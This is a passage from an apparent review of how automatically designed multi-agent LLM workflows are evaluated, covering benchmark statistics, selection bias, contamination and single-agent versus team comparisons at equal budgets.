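Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the learned links more directly. They ran the released code for GPTSwarm and four pruning methods, including AgentPrune. They gave every method the same six agents, with the same prompts and base model, and tested it with five starting structures on four benchmarks. As a control, they removed parts of each structure at random until it was as small as the learned one.

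Across the 20 combinations, GPTSwarm lowered accuracy by an average of 4.7 points, while random pruning, the control, lowered it by 0.1. Nearly all of this difference came from one failure on GSM8K, where GPTSwarm cut links in a chain of agents at a point with no alternative path, and accuracy fell by 86 points. Over the other 19 combinations, GPTSwarm lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, which still shows no advantage over random pruning.

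AgentPrune gained 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 for its random control. AgentPrune also added an average of 1,900 input tokens per query, because it makes a final call that reads every agent's output. This weakens the earlier evidence that AgentPrune saves money, although the increase would have been smaller if the starting system had already included such a call. Only DAGP clearly beat its control (+1.3 points against +0.1). All these tests used small models (four to eight billion parameters), so the results may differ for larger ones.

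MasRouter has fared worse than AFlow in reruns. Its six-point lead over debate disappeared in both of the later comparisons on other base models.

### How much of a gain could be chance?

If a workflow solves 90% of problems like those in HumanEval, the standard error of its score on AFlow's 131 test problems is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 131), or 2.6 points. About a third of test sets of that size would give a score more than 2.6 points away from 90%.

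Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove this error, because each run uses the same problems. Suppose a model always solves 85% of problems, never solves 5%, and solves the remaining 10% half the time. On a test of 131 problems, the standard error of its score is 2.6 points with one run and 2.4 with three. It is still 2.2 with unlimited runs, because the test may contain too many or too few of the problems the model never solves. AFlow scored 90.1 ± 0.0 on HumanEval in the OneFlow experiments. The ± 0.0 reflects only variation between runs, and a different set of 131 problems could easily have moved the score by two or three points.

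For the difference between two systems tested on the same problems, the error depends on how many problems the new system fixes and how many it breaks. AFlow's original HumanEval gain was about ten problems. If the workflow fixed 12 and broke 2, the standard error of the gain would be

√(14 − 10²/131) / 131 = 2.8 percentage points

and a gain of 7.7 points would be unlikely to be chance. The 1.0-point gain in the OneFlow experiments is about one problem and could easily be chance.

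However, sampling error may not explain why these two gains differ. AFlow splits its data with a fixed random seed, so the two groups may well have tested on the same 131 problems. If so, neither had an easier test set, and the difference must come from the workflows the searches found, the baseline prompts, or randomness in the models' answers.

Random variation in the answers can also be large. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues repeated their runs on 500 MMLU questions, scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.1 points, about as large as most of the gains they were checking.

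### Why the best of 20 workflows looks too good

A search adds a bias of its own, because it reports on the workflow that did best. Suppose AFlow produces 20 workflows that are all equally good, each with a 90% chance of solving any problem. Suppose also that it tests each one once on 33 problems and that their results are independent. The chance that a particular workflow solves all 33 is 0.9³³, or 3.1%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

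1 − (1 − 0.031)²⁰ = 47%

On average, the winner scores 98.2%. The search appears to have gained eight points, although it had nothing better to find.

The bias is probably smaller in a real AFlow search, because AFlow runs each workflow five times and workflows with the same base model tend to fail on the same problems. With the mix of problems described above, 20 equally good workflows would differ only on the problems that the model solves half the time, and the winner's score would be about two points too high. However, AFlow also keeps only the validation problems whose scores vary most, which increases the bias because luck matters most on those problems.

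A separate test set corrects the reported score. On new problems, the winner in this example would average 90%, which is its true accuracy. But the test set can't correct the choice of workflow, which the search has already made. If one of the 20 workflows could solve 95% of problems and the other 19 could solve 90%, a search on 33 problems would pick the best one only about 21% of the time. The rest of the time, the test set would give an unbiased score for a workflow that was not the best. Picking the best workflow more often would require more validation problems, or candidates that differ by more than five points.

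A test set no longer protects against lucky scores if researchers use it to pick the winner. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in the original ADAS experiment on ARC. The ADAS researchers confirmed to Jwalapuram and colleagues that they had scored all the candidate agents on the test set and reported the best, so the discovered agent's score of 13.7% is probably too high. When Jwalapuram and colleagues ran newer ADAS searches on science questions, validation accuracy often peaked early and then fell, as it would if the peaks were luck.

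Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, measured how well search gains carry over to new tasks. They used ADAS and AFlow to improve existing agents that move through simulated buildings, then tested the winners on tasks the search had not used. An AFlow version of the navigation agent MapGPT stayed ahead of the original, succeeding on 46.0% of new tasks against 39.4%. An ADAS version of another navigation agent, SmartWay, had gained 4.0 points during the search but scored 9.0 points below the original on new tasks. Most of that loss came from a step the search had added, a vote among three samples.

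Repeated testing would not have caught every problem. Zhou and colleagues excluded one high-scoring AFlow version of SmartWay because it used information that only the evaluation program should have had.

### Old benchmarks and their replacements

HumanEval and GSM8K now leave little for a workflow to improve. If a plain call solves 97% of HumanEval, only about four of 131 test problems remain, and a perfect workflow would gain three points. The programming and mathematics benchmarks in the first table have also been public since 2021, so their problems and solutions may be in the training data of any recent model. Because the plain call and the workflow use the same base model, contamination can raise both scores. This makes them poor evidence of performance on new problems, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the difference between them. None of the reruns measures the size of this effect.

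High accuracy can also limit what a method learns. If all four workflows that MaAS samples for a training query answer correctly, it can learn only from their differences in cost. When Jwalapuram and colleagues trained MaAS with GPT-5 on a web-research benchmark, 74% of the operators it chose were direct calls. On science questions, where costs differed less, it chose the available operators almost equally often.

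Jwalapuram and colleagues made the comparison on harder and newer tasks. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, HLE-Maths contains advanced mathematics problems, and SWE-Bench Lite requires repairs to real software. BrowseComp-Plus requires a search through a fixed collection of more than 100,000 documents. A program generates the finance problems in SMFR from share prices, so models can't have memorised the answers. The table gives the results with GPT-5.

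| Benchmark | Test problems | One answer, chain of thought | Self-consistency | AFlow | MaAS | ADAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 166 | 87.1 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 85.2 |
| HLE-Maths | 168 | 29.9 | 33.9 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 168 | 43.9 | 57.1 | 39.1 | 32.7 | 27.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 268 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 75.8 | 81.6 | 67.6 |
| SMFR | 588 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 | 20.2 |

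AFlow scored below self-consistency on all five benchmarks and below a single answer on three. MaAS and ADAS beat self-consistency only on HLE-Maths, by one or two problems. The differences on GPQA-Diamond and HLE-Maths are small enough to be due to chance, but those on SWE-Bench Lite are much too large for that.

The setup put the automatic methods at a disadvantage, though. AFlow could use only three operators (an ordinary call, chain of thought and voting), so it had no Test operator for the programming task. This may also be why half of its 14 final workflows ran one prompt three times and took a vote. Each search had only 32 validation problems, or 16 for SMFR. With GPT-5, ADAS ran for as few as five rounds instead of its usual 30. For the two baselines, Jwalapuram and colleagues reported the best scores they observed, which introduces the same selection bias in the baselines' favour.

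The statistical problem remains on new benchmarks too. At GPT-5's level of accuracy, the standard error is about 2.6 points on GPQA-Diamond and 3.7 on HLE-Maths. GPQA-Diamond is also close to saturation, since GPT-5 solves 87% of it with one answer per question.

### What a fair report would contain

In their survey, Yue and colleagues recommend publishing the workflow itself, how it varies between queries, and the tokens, model calls, tool calls, time and money it uses. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a higher score came from a better structure or from hidden retries. They also recommend testing whether a workflow still works when someone rephrases a query or a tool fails.

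The disagreements over AFlow show that reports need to describe the baseline in as much detail as the workflow. They should give the plain call's prompt, temperature and answer format, and list the problems in each set. If the workflow can run code on tests, at least one hand-written baseline should be able to do the same. Methods that remove links need to be compared with removing links at random, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did.

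Researchers should also repeat the whole search, because rerunning only the winning workflow can't show how much the result depends on one lucky search. Reporting both the winner's validation and test scores would show how much of its apparent gain disappeared on new problems.

A report should count the problems that only the workflow solved and those that only the baseline solved, because these counts determine how large the test set has to be. If a workflow changes the outcome on 10% of problems and gains three points overall, the test set needs about 440 problems for the gain to reach twice its standard error. That is more than three times as many as AFlow's HumanEval test set contains.

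## Can a single agent do the same work for less?

When AFlow builds a workflow for GPT-4o-mini, every call goes to the same model and only the instructions change. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, the OneFlow paper, argues that such a homogeneous workflow doesn't need separate agents. One agent can play the programmer, then the tester, then the reviser in a single conversation. This should also be cheaper, because the model can reuse earlier computation instead of processing the same text again at every step.

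### One conversation for every role

An LLM's answer depends only on the text it receives and on chance. If one agent receives the same role prompt and earlier messages that a separate tester would have received, it will give the same answers with the same probabilities. OneFlow's developers state this as a proposition. The single agent and the separate agents produce the same distribution of transcripts if three conditions hold:

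1. A tool always has the same effect when it receives the same input.
2. The choice of the next step depends only on the messages and tool results so far.
3. The model picks its words by a fixed rule, or both versions use the same random draws.

The proof is by induction. Both versions start with the same query. If their transcripts match before a given step, both select the same next role, the model receives the same text and gives the same answer, and any tool returns the same result, so the transcripts still match after it.

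A single agent can save computation by reusing its key-value (KV) cache, which stores the numbers a model computes for each token it has processed. Suppose a query has 1,000 tokens, and three roles each have a 100-token prompt and write a 300-token answer. Separate agents that read the query and all earlier answers process 1,100 + 1,400 + 1,700 = 4,200 input tokens. A single agent with a cache processes the query and the three prompts once each, for 1,300 input tokens, and writes the same 900 tokens of output.

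However, the version that saves money differs from the one in the proof. In the proof, each new role prompt replaces the last one at the start of the text, but a cache can be reused only while the text before it stays the same. OneFlow therefore adds each role prompt to the end of the conversation. As a result, the agent's context includes the instructions and intermediate work of every earlier role, while a separate agent may receive only the outputs that the workflow passes to it.

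The difference could matter most when a workflow requires several drafts, a case the proposition doesn't cover. Separate agents write their drafts without seeing one another's. A single agent in one conversation sees its first draft when it writes the second, so it might repeat a mistake or deliberately try another approach.

### OneFlow's designer and reviewer

OneFlow uses AFlow's search but includes cost in the score, and it splits the optimiser model's job between a designer and a reviewer. The designer reads a workflow's earlier edits and a log of its mistakes, then proposes a bold change. The reviewer sees the scores and costs of the best workflows so far and looks for a cheaper way to carry out the same idea. Its prompt includes a warning against using more than about five calls per problem unless they are necessary.

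The designer alone found accurate but expensive workflows, so the developers added the reviewer. The search tends to produce workflows with fewer agents and longer prompts, and one agent can run these workflows in a single conversation.

### The same workflows run both ways

The developers also ran AFlow's own workflows both ways with GPT-4o-mini. The costs are for the whole test set.

| Benchmark | Score, separate agents | Score, one agent | Cost, separate agents | Cost, one agent |
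|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 | 91.1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 78.8 | $0.39 | $0.28 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.9 | $1.13 | $0.70 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 53.8 | $2.34 | $2.04 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 68.4 | $1.44 | $0.53 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.77 | $0.35 |

The single agent cut the total cost by 35% but scored an average of 1.2 points lower than the separate agents. It scored lower on four of the six benchmarks, although the developers conclude that it matches or slightly exceeds the separate agents. Its 3.7-point loss on HotpotQA is much larger than the variation between runs, while its gain on HumanEval amounts to about one problem.

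Caching lowers only the cost of input, which explains why the savings vary so much. On DROP, input fell from about 4,000 tokens per question to 1,100. On HumanEval, the model's output made up nearly three-quarters of the cost, and a single agent wrote as much as several agents did.

The savings are also estimates. The developers counted every message in each finished conversation once, as if reusing cached text were free. Providers usually charge a reduced price for it, so the real savings would be smaller.

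OneFlow's workflows scored about as well with one agent as with separate agents (an average of 79.4 versus 79.0), and the estimated cost fell from $2.14 to $1.71. But most of OneFlow's saving over AFlow, whose workflows cost $6.28 with separate agents, comes from the design of the workflow. On HotpotQA, OneFlow's score, cost and token counts were the same both ways, probably because the workflow makes only one call.

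For the open model Qwen-3 8B, the developers measured speed directly on HumanEval, with the cache switched on.

| Workflow | Run by | pass@1 | Seconds per problem | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | Separate agents | 86.8% | 55.0 | 2,302 | 1,753 |
| AFlow | One agent | 90.5% | 53.5 | 3,269 | 1,739 |
| OneFlow | Separate agents | 87.0% | 4.3 | 920 | 148 |
| OneFlow | One agent | 87.4% | 4.8 | 1,288 | 159 |

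Here the single agent was at least as accurate, but it saved almost no time. It read about 40% more input because the conversation kept growing, though the cache roughly offset this. On OneFlow's workflow, the single agent solved 31% fewer problems per second. Choosing OneFlow's workflow over AFlow's, however, cut the time by more than 90%.

These experiments support the claim that a designed workflow helps. When one agent ran OneFlow's workflows, they beat self-consistency by an average of 4.2 points for less than a third of the cost. These figures exclude MATH, where the self-consistency score looks faulty. The developers dispute the separate claim that such a workflow needs multiple agents to run it. Their evidence is good for short workflows and weaker for AFlow's longer ones, where one agent was cheaper but usually a little less accurate.

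### A pilot with two base models

Different base models can't share a cache within one conversation, so the argument for a single agent doesn't extend to heterogeneous workflows. The OneFlow paper tests whether mixing models is worth the extra cost by having AFlow design workflows that use both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The mixed workflows averaged 79.5 over the six benchmarks, almost the same as OneFlow's workflows run by GPT-4o-mini alone (79.4), but cost nearly four times as much. OneFlow's workflows for Claude alone averaged 80.4. The mixed workflows had the highest scores on MATH and HotpotQA, but by less than half a point.

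The pilot covers only one pair of models and one search method. The search prompt also instructed the optimiser model to give both models a meaningful role, which left little room for workflows that used the better model throughout. The developers expect a well-designed mixture to do better, for example by sending only the hard steps to a stronger model.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

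Most of OneFlow's benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer without acting on anything. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested longer tasks in which an agent acts, sees the result and decides what to do next. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The April 2026 version of the preprint covers 260 combinations of model, task and type of team, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

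Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four types of team. In an independent team, three agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three agents. In a decentralised team, the agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message one another. The table gives average success rates (%) for the single agent and two of the teams.

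| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research questions for a financial analyst | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a command line | 34.4 | 27.8 | – |
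| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

The finance tasks divide easily. One agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third studies the effect on operations. The centralised team gained 28 points (81% in relative terms), the largest gain in the study.

In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed an agent. All four types of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms.

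Kim and colleagues' settings suggest that the systems did not use equal computation, although the paper describes it as equal. The single agent could take at most 10 steps and used 7 turns on average, while a decentralised team could take 27 steps and used 26 turns. Part of the finance gain may therefore come from doing more work. Even the independent team, whose agents never communicated, gained about 20 of the 28 points. The teams' losses on PlanCraft are more convincing because they occurred despite the extra steps.

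### Do stronger models still need a team?

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Above that level, a team has fewer failures to fix and can spoil work that one agent would have got right. In their statistical model, this appears as a negative interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents.

The 45% threshold is a rough guide at best. The interaction has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 results are treated as independent, but 0.105 after adjusting for the results coming from only six benchmarks. The decentralised team also gained 3.5 points on Workbench, where the single agent scored well above 45%, and the centralised team lost 6.6 points on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below it.

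Results are mixed for three newer models that Kim and colleagues left out of the original analysis. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three models have the same score on a general index of ability, so overall ability doesn't determine how much a model gains from a team. The gains are slightly overstated because the comparison uses the best of four teams.

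Predicting which team will do best is harder than deciding whether to use one. Kim and colleagues' formula correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the held-out combinations from the original benchmarks. For the three newer models, it predicted the hybrid team every time, but that team never came first.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

Few experiments give a team and a single agent exactly the same resources, but an unequal comparison can still be informative. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proposes that a team's win counts as evidence only if the single agent had at least as many resources, while a win or tie for the single agent counts if it had no more than the team. If resources are measured in turns, the team's losses on PlanCraft count under this rule, but its gains in finance don't.

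A debate uses more tokens than its number of agents suggests, because every agent reads the others' answers. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only the previous round's answers, the same number of tokens would pay for

k = KT + (T − 1) K (K − 1) r

independent answers, where r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and answer. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, r is 0.5 and k is 10 + 10 = 20. A fair vote would therefore use 20 answers, not five.

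Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found that weak baselines explain many of the gains from using teams of agents. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer from one agent, but in 53 of these it did not beat several sampled answers from one agent. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with several samples or a matched budget. Their average was lower than the baselines' in eight of the studies and higher in one.

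Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a single agent might have an advantage. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a document can lose facts but can't add any, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with C as with M. Real models are not ideal readers. They can miss facts in a long text, and they can benefit from more time to think, which a team is one way to provide.

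Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five types of team on questions that require several linked facts, using four models. The single agent and each team had the same total limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before answering, and each team divided this limit among its agents. The table gives average accuracy in percent over two benchmarks for the single agent and three of the teams.

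| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Agents in sequence | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 39.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

The single agent's lead was largest at a limit of 1,000 tokens and nearly disappeared at 10,000, except against agents working in sequence. Tran and Kiela discount the results at 100 tokens because the models had too few tokens to reason usefully. The limits were upper bounds, and the single agent used fewer thinking tokens than the teams, so it was still cheaper when the two nearly tied at a high limit.

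For automatic design, a fair comparison also has to include the search. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compares two prompt searches given the same total number of model calls. One search improved a single agent's prompt, and the other improved the prompts of a planner, an executor and a critic. Every agent used the same seven-billion-parameter model.

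On 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, the optimised single agent succeeded on 75.4% and the team on 76.9%, a difference of two tasks. The team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The team's search ended with empty prompts for the planner and critic, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. In an online shopping test, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, but this difference could be due to chance. These results cover only one small model and one fixed team structure, and a larger model might make better use of a planner.

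Some multi-agent systems do beat a single agent. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six existing multi-agent systems with one agent on ten benchmarks, all using GPT-4.1 and the same tools. EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, scored 79.7% against the single agent's 76.7% but used 27% more tokens. About two-thirds of its lead came from one set of reasoning problems. The other five systems scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent, and one of them, ChatEval, used more than four times as many tokens.

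A team of agents can lose accuracy when its discussion replaces right answers with wrong ones, as ChatEval's did on GSM8K. Fu and colleagues compared the mathematics agent's first answer with the team's final answer on 371 problems. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and changed 36 right ones to wrong.

The best result for a team in this study came from Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and assigns it to other agents. On GAIA, Jarvis solved 46.7% of 165 tasks, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. This counts as a real win by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule. However, the result comes from one run, and the lead of 15 tasks has a standard error of about nine tasks if the two sets of results are independent.

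### Working in parallel

A team can finish sooner than one agent even if it costs as much. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) describes a software repair that takes 11 turns in a single loop. A graph could do it in six rounds by searching and reading two files at once, then trying two repairs while another step updates the documentation. Wei presents this as a design and has no experiments showing how often real tasks can be divided this way. The graph would save time rather than tokens, and many current models can already request several tool calls in one turn.

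Single-agent execution loses some of this speed because a single conversation has to produce drafts one after another, while three separate agents can write three at the same time. Someone waiting for an answer might reasonably pay more for the separate agents.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in experiments on building web applications, the number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept growing. Token counts don't measure the quality of the applications, so the team size with the fewest tokens per agent may not produce the best ones.

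### Giving each agent its own context

Separate agents may also help because each can read only what it needs. A single agent that keeps its whole history may lose track of the relevant facts, which might partly explain why it did worse on HotpotQA. Separate contexts can also save tokens. Wei cites a planning system that cut token use by up to 82% by giving each subtask its own history.

Tran and Kiela tested whether a team of agents handles a damaged context better than a single agent does. They replaced some of the tokens in questions given to Qwen3-30B with random ones. With 30% replaced, the single agent did better than agents in sequence, but with 70% replaced, the sequence did clearly better. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead, so a longer context alone was not enough to favour the team.

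Agents also have a reason to communicate when each holds different evidence. Suppose three agents each know one binary digit, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty.

In practice, agents may not share or use the right facts. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different parts of the evidence for a four-option multiple-choice question, debate scored below random guessing. The experiment used a single open model, so stronger models might do better.

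The type of task may also matter. *CuriousTogether* (2026) compared scores per thousand tokens and found that one agent was most efficient at answering questions, while teams were most efficient at writing stories and reducing stereotypes. But a system with poor results can rank well on this measure if it uses few tokens, so the measure doesn't show which system did better work.

### Mixing models

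A team can also combine models with different strengths, which one conversation with one model cannot do. X-MAS and LLMSelector both improved results this way. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus and found that the benefit depended on how the agents worked together.

Centralised teams that mixed models scored an average of 12.6 points lower than similar teams that used only the stronger model. For each pair of strong and weak models from the same company, the team did better when the stronger model carried out the subtasks than when it was the orchestrator. Mixing models raised the scores of decentralised teams by an average of 2.0 points, or two tasks in 100.

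Mixing models may therefore be more useful for saving money than for raising accuracy. A debate between one GPT-5 agent and two agents on the much smaller and cheaper GPT-5 nano succeeded on 51% of tasks, compared with 50% for three GPT-5 agents, a difference of one task.
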